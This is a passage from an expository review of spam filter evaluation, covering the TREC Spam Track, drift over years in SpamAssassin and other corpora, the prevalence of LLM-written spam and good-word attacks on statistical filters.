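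Much of the difference between filters came from their thresholds. Bogofilter flagged 7 ham messages as spam and missed 6.63% of the spam, while SpamProbe flagged 31 and missed 1.03%. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.9992 and 0.9991, so comparing them on only one type of error would make one filter look far better than the other. The same holds for SpamBayes and SpamAssassin's learning component, which also descend from Graham's design. DSPAM and CRM114 did worse at every threshold.

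Cormack and Lynam also sorted the lost ham by type. Personal letters made up about half of X's ham, and four variants lost none of them. CRM114 lost 135, or about 3%. Most of the lost ham was advertising, news digests, mailing-list messages and automatic responses to online transactions. Cormack and Lynam suggest that such messages may be less critical, but that is doubtful for the transaction messages, which include receipts, travel itineraries and passwords. These made up about 4% of X's ham, but 3 of the 6 messages that the best variant lost.

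### A fixed rule set as a gauge of drift

The rules-only variant never learned, so any change in its error rate had to come from the mail. Cormack and Lynam estimated the change by fitting a curve to the probability $P$ of an error on the $n$-th message:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta n$$

The fitted rate of missed spam rose from 7.73% to 11.37%, a statistically significant increase, while the rate of flagged ham showed no significant trend. X's spam had therefore become harder for these rules to catch. None of the variants that received true labels missed more spam at the end than at the start, though the fitted improvements for SpamBayes and the combined SpamAssassin variant were small enough to be chance.

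Cormack and Lynam interpret the rise as spammers adapting to filters, but the gauge cannot distinguish adaptation from ordinary drift. In a sample of the spam that the rules missed, only about half was advertising. Another 24% was backscatter, which consists of bounce messages not written to evade filters, and 20% carried viruses. Backscatter and viruses do not explain the upward trend, however, because both peaked in the first half of the mail, the viruses around message 6,000 and the backscatter around message 17,000, and so would have made the fitted line flatter. Either new disguises or new topics made the later spam harder to catch.

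The gauge has another weakness. Cormack and Lynam used the version of each filter that was current in February 2004, after most of the test mail had arrived. SpamAssassin's rule writers could have seen much of the spam then in circulation. If they had, the rules would have done better on the earlier mail than a rule set frozen in August 2003, and part of the rise would come from the rules going out of date after their last revision.

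The learning filters' steady results also don't show how much drift the filters had to overcome. These filters started with no training, so they would have improved over the eight months even if the mail had never changed. Their curves combine that improvement with any harm from drift, so they show only that learning at least offset the drift in this mailbox.

By the fitted curve, the two self-trained variants improved most, from missing 16% or 18% of spam to missing under 3%. But the curve describes them poorly, because they had done much better before the virus outbreak than its starting point suggests. Cormack warns that a self-trained filter that wrongly accepts one kind of spam may then learn that this kind is legitimate.

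### The TREC Spam Track

Testing on one mailbox cannot show how well filters work on other people's mail. In 2005, Cormack and Lynam took their method to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has research groups test their systems on common data. The Spam Track ran for three years and used ten main corpora with 719,461 messages in total.

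The track also tested filters on private mail without releasing the messages to participants. Participants ran their filters on public corpora themselves and submitted working programs, which the owners of private mail ran on their own machines. Every program had to accept the same five commands: start, classify a message, learn a ham message, learn a spam message, and finish. Because the messages were raw, the test also exposed faults that would not appear with prepared word lists. In 2005, for example, one filter from IBM failed on every message larger than 100 kilobytes.

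For the 2005 public corpus, Cormack and Lynam took about 43,000 Enron messages with nearly complete headers and added about 50,000 newer spam messages, altered to look as if they had reached Enron's server in 2001 and 2002. They then trained two filters on the mixture and searched the filters' dictionaries for signs of the forgery, such as incorrect use of daylight saving time. Results on the public corpus differed from those on the private corpora no more than the private corpora's results differed from one another, although Cormack and Lynam had expected a large difference.

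But the private corpora differed a great deal. The table shows the share of ham flagged, then the share of spam missed, for two filters at their default thresholds. "Compression" is a filter by Andrej Bratko and Bogdan Filipič of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia.

| Corpus | Spam messages | Spam as share of mail | Bogofilter | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 52,790 | 57% | 0.01% / 10.47% | 0.23% / 0.95% |
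| Mr X | 40,048 | 82% | 0.08% / 6.51% | 1.52% / 0.34% |
| T. M. | 19,516 | 11% | 0.11% / 18.41% | 0.36% / 3.43% |
| S. B. | 775 | 11% | 0.00% / 73.03% | 0.16% / 11.74% |

Bogofilter missed 7% of Mr X's spam and 73% of S. B.'s. S. B. received only 775 spam messages, so the filters had few examples to learn from. The low proportion of spam in S. B.'s mail does not explain the difference by itself, because T. M.'s mail had about the same proportion and Bogofilter missed far less of T. M.'s spam. Someone who read only the result for Mr X would have badly misjudged how well Bogofilter would work for S. B.

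The compression filter did surprisingly well in 2005. It builds two statistical models of the kind that file-compression programs use to predict the next character, one from all the spam so far and one from all the ham. It classifies a message as spam if the spam model can compress it into fewer bits than the ham model can. The filter does not need to split the text into words, so a misspelled word can still resemble its correct form.

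To rank filters without deciding how bad each kind of error is, the track averaged the two error rates on a logarithmic scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{lam})=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(\text{FPR})+\operatorname{logit}(\text{FNR})}{2},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and lam is the resulting score. Halving the odds of either error improves lam by the same amount. Unlike accuracy, lam does not depend on how much of the mail is spam, but a filter with useless results can still score well. Bogofilter missed 73% of the spam in S. B.'s mail but ranked third of 53 filters by lam because it flagged no ham.

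### Late, missing and requested labels

The replay assumes that the user reports each error before the next message arrives. Real users read their mail in batches, so in 2006 the track added a test with delayed labels. According to Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, the delays were random and averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the corpus, which amounted to several days of mail. Each filter ran on four corpora, once with immediate labels and once with delayed ones.

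The table shows results for four filters, from figures in Cormack's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007). Each number is how often, per 10,000 random pairs of one ham and one spam message, the ham message got the higher spam score. This is 1 − AUC, multiplied by 10,000, so lower is better. The first number is for immediate labels and the second for delayed ones.

| Filter | Public, English | Public, Chinese | Mr X, 2005–06 | S. B., later mail |
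| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSBF-Lua | 5.4 / 16.7 | 0.4 / 6.7 | 3.6 / 6.5 | 13.0 / 36.9 |
| Tufts University | 6.0 / 20.4 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 6.9 / 14.5 | 33.8 / 69.2 |
| Jožef Stefan Institute | 6.1 / 24.6 | 0.8 / 11.2 | 8.1 / 6.3 | 16.3 / 42.8 |
| Humboldt University | 15.6 / 19.6 | 3.5 / 5.0 | 21.0 / 22.9 | 62.3 / 81.0 |

Delaying the labels by a few days usually multiplied the ranking errors of the three best filters by two to four. The Humboldt filter's errors changed much less, probably because its developers had trained it extensively beforehand and it therefore relied less on fresh labels. It was clearly behind the other three with immediate labels, but it beat two of them with delayed labels on the English corpus. A test that assumes immediate labels may therefore pick the wrong filter for a user who labels messages late.

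The Chinese corpus was easy for every good filter. Its ham came from a mailing list and its spam from an address set up to attract spam, and a filter can exploit the difference in source, as with Ling-Spam. The organisers expected this from a trial run and used the corpus mainly to find out whether any filter worked only on Western text.

Cormack considered withholding some labels altogether in 2006, but argued that this would amount to training on a smaller corpus. That is true if the missing labels are random, but some people never report anything, and their mail may differ from the mail of those who do. The track tested this case in 2007. According to NIST's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008), filters in the "partial feedback" test received labels only for mail to some of a server's users but had to classify everyone's. The delayed test also became harsher: filters received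 labels for the first 10,000 messages of the public corpus, or the first 20,000 of X's newest mail, and none after that.

Unlike the earlier public corpora, this one contained only ham and spam that had reached the same server in the same period, from April to July 2007. Many of the accounts were either abandoned but still attracting spam, or decoys that the organisers had published on the web and signed up for various services. The corpus was therefore a real sequence of mail to one server, but it contained little ordinary correspondence.

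The track also let filters choose which labels to request. In 2006, a filter could scan the first 90% of a corpus and request labels for 100, 200, 400 or more messages before classifying the remaining 10%. The Humboldt filter requested labels for the messages that were hardest for it to classify. It did very well with few labels, but less well than other filters with many. In 2007, filters made their requests as the mail arrived, within a fixed quota. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, came close to the results of full labelling with a small fraction of the labels. This suggests that most labels in the standard replay did little to improve their filter, and that a user who answers a few well-chosen questions could be nearly as useful as the ideal user.

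### Batch tests, live tests and advertised rates

Cormack and Bratko's *Batch and Online Spam Filter Comparison* (2006) compared test methods. A support vector machine and logistic regression matched Bogofilter under cross-validation but lost to it in the replay. The paper left unclear whether the two methods were unsuited to a stream of mail or had been crudely adapted to it.

The later TREC results favour the second explanation. Sculley and Wachman's filter, a support vector machine that saved time by updating its model less often and stopping its calculations early, came close to the best results on the public corpora of 2005 and 2006. Lynam (2009), in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement*, counts both support vector machines and logistic regression among the methods that produced new best filters during the track. Replay had therefore ranked particular programs correctly without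 showing which learning method was better.

Replay also excludes some of the evidence that filters use. Many filters check blacklists of known spam senders, which change by the hour and cannot easily be recorded, so TREC banned network access. Lynam names two other defences that a laboratory may have to exclude: challenge-response, which asks an unknown sender to confirm a message, and greylisting, which temporarily rejects a message and accepts it if the sending server tries again. Both depend on how the sender reacts, which replaying recorded mail cannot reproduce.

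*MIT Spam Conference 2007* (Virus Bulletin, 2007) describes a test that shows how much sender information can contribute. Alberto Trevino and J. J. Ekstrom of Brigham Young University ignored the text and looked only for forged details in the headers and in the information the sending server gave about itself. They caught 91.7% of the spam and flagged 0.87% of the ham. This accuracy is much worse than that of the best learning filters, but the method works in any language, and spammers can't evade it by rewording a message.

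Live tests can include such evidence. For the 2007 Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS), the organisers planned to send filters live mail for 24 hours, with simulated user feedback. The 2008 challenge combined a live competition with laboratory tests on the live stream and on private mail. A live test cannot be repeated under the same conditions, so a developer who later improves a filter cannot find out how the new version would have done. One day is also too short to show drift, and spammers would not respond to an entrant's filter in that time because they have no reason to notice a program that protects hardly anyone.

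Commercial product tests have the same limits, and some have also used a misleading error rate that divides the number of flagged ham messages by all mail instead of by ham. For the best variant on X's mail, this changes the rate from 0.07% (6 of 9,038) to 0.01% (6 of 49,086). The rate also falls when spam makes up a larger share of the mail. Spam was 82% of X's mail in 2003–04 and 95% in the first half of 2007, so a filter that flagged one ham message in a thousand in both periods would have seemed to improve more than threefold, from 0.018% to 0.005%.

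Block rates that mail providers advertise are even harder to compare with these results. If a provider says it blocks 99.9% of spam, that figure means little without the false positive rate, because a filter can block any share of spam if it may flag enough ham. The figure also depends on how the provider counts the spam it missed. If it relies on users' reports, it may undercount. X left about 1% of all his spam unreported, which is ten times the 0.1% that the provider says it misses.

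### Had spammers failed to defeat the filters?

Cormack and Lynam saw no evidence that spammers' adaptation had made learning filters less effective, either during the eight months or in X's mail more than two years later. After the 2006 track, Cormack went further, saying that the new corpora were no harder than the old ones and that spammers had not defeated content-based filters.

The first statement is well supported for the mail that X received. The results count against the belief, common at the time, that filters became obsolete as fast as people invented them. But the senders of the recorded spam were trying to get past other filters. They did not know how Bogofilter would score a message on X's computer, and they could not reword a message and try again when Bogofilter caught it. The result might not hold if Bogofilter became popular enough for spammers to test their messages against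 it.

The ideal user also helps the filter, by giving it immediate and correct labels. X received about 200 messages a day, so with a delay of 500 to 1,000 messages, a one-day burst of similar spam would be over before the first label arrived. This delay matters more when spammers change their messages faster, but the standard replay leaves it out. The delayed tests include it, but the labels they supply are still always correct. After the 2005 track, Cormack announced plans to model unreliable users, and in a May 2007 message titled *TREC 2007 Spam Track* he again listed "noisy" feedback among the tasks, but none of the four kinds of feedback in the 2007 track included wrong labels.

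Comparing years is also difficult because the filters changed along with the mail. For the 2006 track, Cormack took a random sample of X's mail from October 2005 to April 2006, with the same size and proportion of spam as the first collection. This removed the effect of spam volume, which had grown by about half. The Jožef Stefan Institute's filter went from 6.9 ranking errors per 10,000 pairs on the old mail to 8.1 on the new, and CRM114 went from 5.1 to 13.9. Both improved on S. B.'s mail, the Institute's filter from 28.5 to 16.3 and CRM114 from 188.8 to 29.8, but S. B. now received more than three times as much spam, which gave the filters more examples. Because the teams could also revise their programs between the two years, a steady score may mean that the spam had not become harder to filter, or that it had and the developers had kept up.

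## Old filters on new spam: measuring drift over years

A filter that keeps learning can score steadily even when the mail changes a lot. To measure that change, researchers have to stop training the filter at some date and test it on mail from a different date. But mail from another year often differs in ways other than age.

### One mailbox, training mail of different ages

The cleanest way to avoid this is to stay with one person's mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, used eight months of X's later mail, about 160,000 messages, and eleven months of mail to a second person, J, who lived in a French-speaking country and subscribed to many newsletters. They always tested on the most recent month and trained on a single earlier month, which they moved progressively further into the past. Since the test messages never changed,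 a worse score could not come from a harder test month. In separate series of runs, they made both classes of training mail older, only the ham, or only the spam.

On X's mail, a logistic regression filter trained on the month just before the test made 2 ranking errors per 10,000 pairs of ham and spam. When it was trained on ham and spam that were both six months old, it made about 20, and with seven-month-old mail it made about 10. Replacing only the old spam with new spam, or only the old ham with new ham, made the results much worse, even though the training data was newer. With old ham and new spam, the filter missed almost no spam but flagged a rapidly growing share of the ham, because it had learned to tell new messages from old ones and every message in the test month was new.

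Most of the clues were in the headers. Removing them eliminated the effect, but the filter then made about 60 errors per 10,000 pairs even with the newest training mail. To find the clues, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained the same filter to separate the newest training month from the oldest. Deleting the explicit dates did not measurably help. They also had to delete server names, software version numbers, message identifiers derived from the clock, and signs of daylight saving time. Any test that combines ham of one age with spam of another can have this error, and malware collections have had it too.

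Once the clues were gone, old ham hurt the filter's performance on X's mail more than old spam did. With new ham and old spam, the filter worked nearly as well as with new mail of both kinds. This goes against the usual assumption that spam keeps changing while ordinary mail stays much the same. However, X received only about 1,000 ham messages a month, compared with 19,000 spam, so one month's ham may have been a poor sample of his correspondence.

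J's mail did not confirm the result. Ageing both classes by up to ten months raised errors from about 1.5 to 2.5 per 10,000 pairs, with confidence limits of roughly 0.5 and 5, so there may have been no real loss. For much of that range, old spam raised errors slightly more than old ham did. Some of the errors had nothing to do with spammers. In one run, 26 of the 60 ham messages that the filter flagged were newsletters J had subscribed to during the period, from news organisations such as CNN and the New York Times.

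As its training data aged, a filter that used only the text of messages lost accuracy faster than one that used only the headers. The text-only filter's errors rose from 60 to 170 on X's mail and from 2 to 10 on J's. On J's mail, a filter that used only headers did almost as well as one that used whole messages. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers often rewrite what they send but keep sending it through the same networks of infected computers. The two researchers also tried adding new training mail without discarding the old. Adding both new spam and new ham worked best. Adding only one reduced the errors on that class but increased them on the other, which matters for a provider that can easily collect fresh spam from decoy addresses but has no fresh ham.

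A second experiment within a single mail collection found a much larger loss. Henke, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Spam Detection Based on Feature Evolution to Deal with Concept Drift*, trained a support vector machine on 1,000 messages, most of them from November 2002 to January 2003, and left it unchanged for the next twelve months. Its error rate was 3.07% in the first month, 1.09% in the third and 22.03% in the last. The average was 7.90%, against 0.98% for a version they rebuilt every month. The 0.98% is too low, because they cross-validated the rebuilt version within each month, so its training and test messages came from the same month.

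The unchanged filter did get worse, though, and its errors included missed spam. The last month had 876 messages, of which 130 were ham. An error rate of 22.03% means 193 errors, so even if the filter had flagged every ham message, it would have missed at least 63 spam messages. The share of unfamiliar features in the mail was a poor guide to the error rate. In the third month, 55% of the features were absent from the training data, compared with 43% in the first month, yet the error rate was only about a third of the first month's.

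It is unclear why this filter aged so much faster than the one on J's mail. One possible reason is the amount of training data, since a month of J's mail held about 18,000 messages.

### Six SpamAssassin releases on twelve years of spam

Researchers can measure drift with old software as well as with old training data. Cormack and Lynam had done this with one unchanging set of SpamAssassin rules over eight months. In the 2010 conference paper *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran each of six rule sets, from releases between October 2002 and June 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that Bruce Guenter had collected at decoy addresses since 1998. They switched off blacklists and other outside sources and kept the rules about the message itself.

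Each release's newly added rules matched spam from around the release date most often, and later spam less often. A second measure was which release matched each message best, and by that measure most releases did best on spam from the year before they came out. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

They then compared how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule against it. Some tricks almost disappeared, and others spread.

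| Trick | First release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly forged Microsoft Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
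| Sending computer named by four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The tricks that disappeared seem to have been mostly mistakes in bulk-mailing programs. Once a programmer fixes a bug that produces invalid dates, they disappear from the mail of everyone who uses the new version. The names of the sending computers are harder to change, because they come with the infected home machines that spammers used. A trick may also last because it adds little to a message's spam score. SpamAssassin flags a message at five points by default, so spammers can go on for years using a trick that adds one point.

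Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a SpamAssassin release detects their tactics and switch to others. Some certainly did, but most of the pattern would appear even if no spammer had ever looked at SpamAssassin. Rule writers work from recent spam, so any later change, whatever its cause, makes their rules fit worse. They also tend to target tricks that are common at the time, and a trick targeted at its peak will usually be less common later.

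The timing of one example doesn't fit the paper's explanation well. Disguising words with HTML formatting codes became popular in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. SpamAssassin first included rules against it in the June 2004 release, about six months after the decline began, so that release can't have started the decline. Filtering could still be the cause, because other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

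There is also evidence that many spammers didn't react at all. Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the messages, was spam that the three newest releases caught at least 88% of the time and even the oldest caught more than half the time. This group still made up about a fifth of the spam in 2010. Another 36% got past the three oldest releases almost entirely, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught nearly all of it. Three years after SpamAssassin began catching this second group, it was still almost half of all spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues explain that there are many spammers, some of whom keep using old software or still believe in old methods. Sullivan, in an earlier analysis of 2,500 messages, went further and called the volatility of spam a myth.

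The archive contains no ham, so the experiment can't show whether a newer release caught more spam because its rules were better or because they were stricter.

### Different years or different mail?

In most studies that span many years, the old mail and the new mail come from different sources. In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) trained filters on each of five public corpora and tested them on the other four. The corpora were Ling-Spam, SpamAssassin, Enron-Spam, the TREC corpus of 2007, and CSDMC, which comes from a 2010 data-mining competition and, like SpamAssassin, contains messages from public forums. They note that earlier studies, some as late as 2020, reported accuracies as high as 98.7% for filters tested on mail from 2000 to 2010.

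They built four filters for each corpus by pairing naive Bayes and a support vector machine with each of two ways of weighting words. The table gives the error rates for naive Bayes with one of these weightings. Each row is a test corpus and each column is a training corpus. When a filter was trained and tested on the same corpus, the error rate comes from cross-validation.

| Tested on | Ling-Spam (2000) | SpamAssassin (2002–06) | Enron-Spam (2006) | TREC (2007) | CSDMC (2010) |
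| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling-Spam | 0.9% | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 48.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 25.5% | 2.6% | 35.7% | 15.9% | 6.1% |
| Enron-Spam | 18.2% | 24.4% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| TREC | 24.6% | 24.1% | 18.3% | 3.4% | 22.6% |
| CSDMC | 25.2% | 11.2% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Filters have error rates of 0.9% to 4.5% when tested on the corpus they were trained on, and 6.0% to 48.8% when tested on a different one. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the data and in spammers' strategies, but add that the source of the mail may matter. In their results, the source seems to matter more than the years. SpamAssassin and CSDMC are several years apart but come from similar sources, and filters trained on one have error rates of 6.1% and 11.2% on the other. Enron-Spam and the TREC corpus are dated only a year apart, but the rates are 18.3% and 16.5%. Those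 dates are also somewhat misleading, because Enron's employees wrote their ham years before 2006.

The highest error rate in the table, 48.8%, came from a filter trained on mail from 2010 and tested on Ling-Spam. Spammers' adaptation cannot explain this result, because Ling-Spam is ten years older than the training mail. The filter flagged 56.4% of Ling-Spam's ham as spam, and these roughly 1,360 messages made up 96% of its roughly 1,412 errors. They were legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, a kind of mail that was probably absent from its training data.

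Jáñez-Martino and colleagues also ran all twenty filters on later spam, using messages from 2010 and 2018 in Guenter's archive. Twelve filters caught less of the 2018 spam than of the 2010 spam, but eight caught more, including all four trained on the TREC corpus. The best of those four caught 86.4% of the 2010 spam and 97.2% of the 2018 spam, but it also flagged 74% of Ling-Spam's ham and 73% of Enron's. Its high catch rate in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of durability, since a filter that flags most unfamiliar mail will catch nearly all future spam.

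The researchers tested only on English messages, which made up 76% of the archive in 2010 and 18% in 2018. This keeps the comparison fair to filters trained on English, but it excludes most of the 2018 spam and probably misses the largest change in the archive between those years.

Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year of Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter from 2000 lost accuracy quickly after 2001, while those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on every year. Spam may have changed a great deal early on and then settled down, but the choice of data could also explain these results. There was little spam from 2000 to learn from, and the ham for every year was the same old Enron mail, so a filter that had learned only what Enron's mail looked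 like could score well on spam from any year. The strongest signs of ham included the names "dave" and "daren", and the strongest signs of spam included character encodings that Enron's mail may hardly have used.

### Spam written by language models

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, spammers have had a new way to vary their text. The best estimate of how much they use it comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the email security company Barracuda. By April 2025, according to Barracuda's summary, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), language models had written 51% of the spam in its data. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment, the figure was 14%.

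Nobody can check who wrote a given spam message, so the researchers needed a substitute for ground truth. They assumed that people had written practically everything sent before ChatGPT came out, ran their detectors on that older mail, and counted every alarm as a false positive. Suppose a detector flags a share $q$ of all messages, wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human-written ones, and catches a share $d$ of the machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written messages is then

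$$p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

The false positive rate $f$ is measured on the old mail, from 2022, and the weak point is the assumption that it still holds in 2025. If human spammers have changed their style since then, for instance by using better grammar checkers, the detector's false positive rate may have changed too. Even so, only a very large error in $f$ would reduce the 51% to a small number.

Other published figures vary widely. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* covers phishing emails that got through filters and that users then reported. The share written by AI stayed between 1% and 4% for most of 2025, jumped to 56% in December and was 40% in January 2026. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, the signs Hoxhunt looked for included descriptive comments in the HTML code, which are better evidence of who built the message than of who worded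 it. The December jump may reflect a few large campaigns. The survey *SoK* (2025) repeats a figure from the training company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails make some use of language models. These percentages describe different mail and use different definitions of "AI-generated", so they cannot be combined into a trend.

Less is known about how well filters catch such mail than about how much of it there is. Researchers at Teesside University had GPT-4 write 63 phishing emails and sent them to accounts at three large providers. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But Yahoo also flagged between 58% and 66% of the legitimate messages that the researchers had a model write. It may have been reacting to the unfamiliar sender or to the style of the text. The result also doesn't show that machine-written phishing gets through more easily than human-written phishing.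 Testing that would require sending human-written phishing from the same accounts.

Language models can also filter email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails and flagged no legitimate ones. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, having no false positives would only rule out a false positive rate above about 0.8%, and the actual bound is weaker because some of the emails were phishing. Spam may be harder for these models. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports strong results on phishing but trouble telling spam from legitimate mail. This is plausible because what counts as spam depends on the reader, while a fake bank login is fraudulent whoever receives it.

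Some evidence suggests that a filter can handle machine-written phishing without training on any. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector, built with several language models and trained only on classic phishing and harmless mail. It reached an F1 score of 91% on a dataset with 333 machine-written spear-phishing emails, which target particular people. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it depends on the mix of mail in the test. However, this tested the detector on a new kind of message rather than on mail from a later year.

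A language model is harder to test properly on later mail than SpamAssassin is. The mail must be newer than the model's training text, and the old public corpora have been on the web for about two decades. Researchers have tried ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini on the SpamAssassin corpus, for example, but either model may have been trained on those messages. A fair test would need private spam and ham from the same mailboxes, all received after the model's training ended.

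### How much of the change is the spammers' doing?

Some changes in spam are clearly meant to evade filters. Writing "v.ia.g.ra", for example, doesn't make an advertisement easier to read. In July 2026, OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* listed Barracuda's finding of over a million phishing emails that contained hidden harmless text. The recipient never sees that text, so its only plausible use is to mislead a filter. Counting messages with such changes over the years measures at least the visible part of adversarial drift.

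Spammers' reasons for using machine-written text are less clear. Hao and colleagues found it more formal and more correct than human-written spam, but no different in urgency. Better English may help a message get past a filter, but it may also help persuade the reader, which spammers would want even without filters. Some messages in the data looked like reworded copies of each other. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which wording gets past defences and which gets more clicks, but the messages alone aren't enough to distinguish those two aims.

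A study needs a comparison to show that a filter caused a change in spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues compared each trick's use with its own earlier use. A stronger design would also follow similar tricks that no rule yet covered. If the tricks covered by rules declined faster over the same months, the rules would be the likely cause, though spammers might still be responding to a commercial filter that had added the same rule. Training on one corpus and testing on another cannot show that a filter caused the change, because the ham, the language and the collection method change along with the spam.

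Like the TREC replays, these experiments are also limited because the senders of the recorded spam were not responding to the filter under test. The SpamAssassin releases showed that many of them hardly adapted even to a famous filter.

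## Good-word attacks: testing a filter against a spammer who responds

In a good-word attack, a spammer pads a message with words that are typical of legitimate mail. Suppose a naive Bayes filter gives an advertisement log-odds of +6 of being spam, or about 400 to 1, and flags everything above 0. The spammer adds words worth −0.5 each, which need only be about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Twelve of them bring the score down to 0, so the filter delivers the message even though the advertisement has not changed.

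A good-word attack is a form of evasion, which means changing a harmful item so that a trained classifier lets it through. The spammer has to know which words make the filter more likely to pass a message. Graham argued in December 2002 that spammers could not find out, because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms used in that person's work, and these differ for each recipient. Over the next three years, several researchers tested how much a spammer would need to know.

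### Random words and common words

In 2004, Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter, which he describes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he included a remote image in each message that showed the attacker whether it had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. He considered this attack impractical, and a mail program can prevent it by not loading remote images.

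The same year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added words to a short advertisement for a spyware remover and tested the results on two filters. They tried seven amounts of added words, from 10 to 400, and made 1,000 variants for each. CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", rated 978 variants unsure and none as ham when the additions were 100 random dictionary words, but it accepted 943 as ham when they were 100 common English words. After SpamBayes was trained on the original advertisement, it still accepted 735.

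These 943 successes all come from one advertisement, so they are weaker evidence than successes with 943 different messages would be. The test messages also had very few headers, and Graham-Cumming reports that critics objected to this because most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. He overstates the result in one respect when he writes that 50 common words were enough to get the message past SpamBayes. At 50 words, the filter rated 984 variants unsure and none as ham.

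### How many words a spammer needs

Lowd and Meek had much better data for their 2005 study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which is another name for logistic regression. Both give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and compare the total with a threshold.

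"Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters" calculated how far above the threshold the median blocked spam message scored, and how many words of average weight from a given list would close that gap. Adding that many words to each message would get half of the blocked spam through. In passive attacks the spammer could only guess which words were good, while in active attacks the spammer could also send test messages through the filter to see which ones it blocked.

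| How the spammer chose words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a dictionary | No number works | No number works | None |
| Common in English | 898 | 845 | None |
| Common in English compared with spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

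Adding random words made a message look more like spam. The most effective passive attack used only publicly available collections of ordinary English and an archive of spam. But its figures are for the best of four word lists against each filter, and the list that worked best against naive Bayes, taken from Reuters news, worked worst against maximum entropy. A spammer who did not know which filter was in use would have needed at least 256 words to be sure of reaching the halfway mark, whichever list they used.

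Active attacks are more worthwhile when more people share the filter. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham's argument about personal vocabulary therefore does not apply to a large provider that uses one filter for everybody.

The ranking of the two filters also reversed under attack. At the same false positive rate, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so it would have looked better in a test on recorded mail. But it relied on a few words with very large weights, and a spammer who found them needed only a third as many words to defeat it as to defeat naive Bayes. Limiting the size of the weights forced the spammer to use 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

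Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to flag 10% of the ham, partly because many of the users' labels were wrong. When they tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable. A filter that loses as little legitimate mail as users expect would probably be even easier to get past.

They then tested retraining, the only defence they found effective. They added words to each spam message, one at a time from a list of 1,000, until it passed or had 100 extra words. Naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the list held the first good words found, and 87% less when it held the strongest ones. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining on 5,000 messages in which the spam carried such words, both filters blocked within 1.5% of the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack.

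This recovery is probably close to the best case. Lowd and Meek gave the new messages extra weight by copying them, and chose the number of copies that worked best on the test mail. Every attack message reached the filter with a label, and the spammer could not look for new words afterwards. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

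### A game with costs on both sides

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already tried to build a filter that anticipates the attack. They pointed out that existing methods for handling drift accounted for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. They instead treated filtering as a game in which each side has costs.

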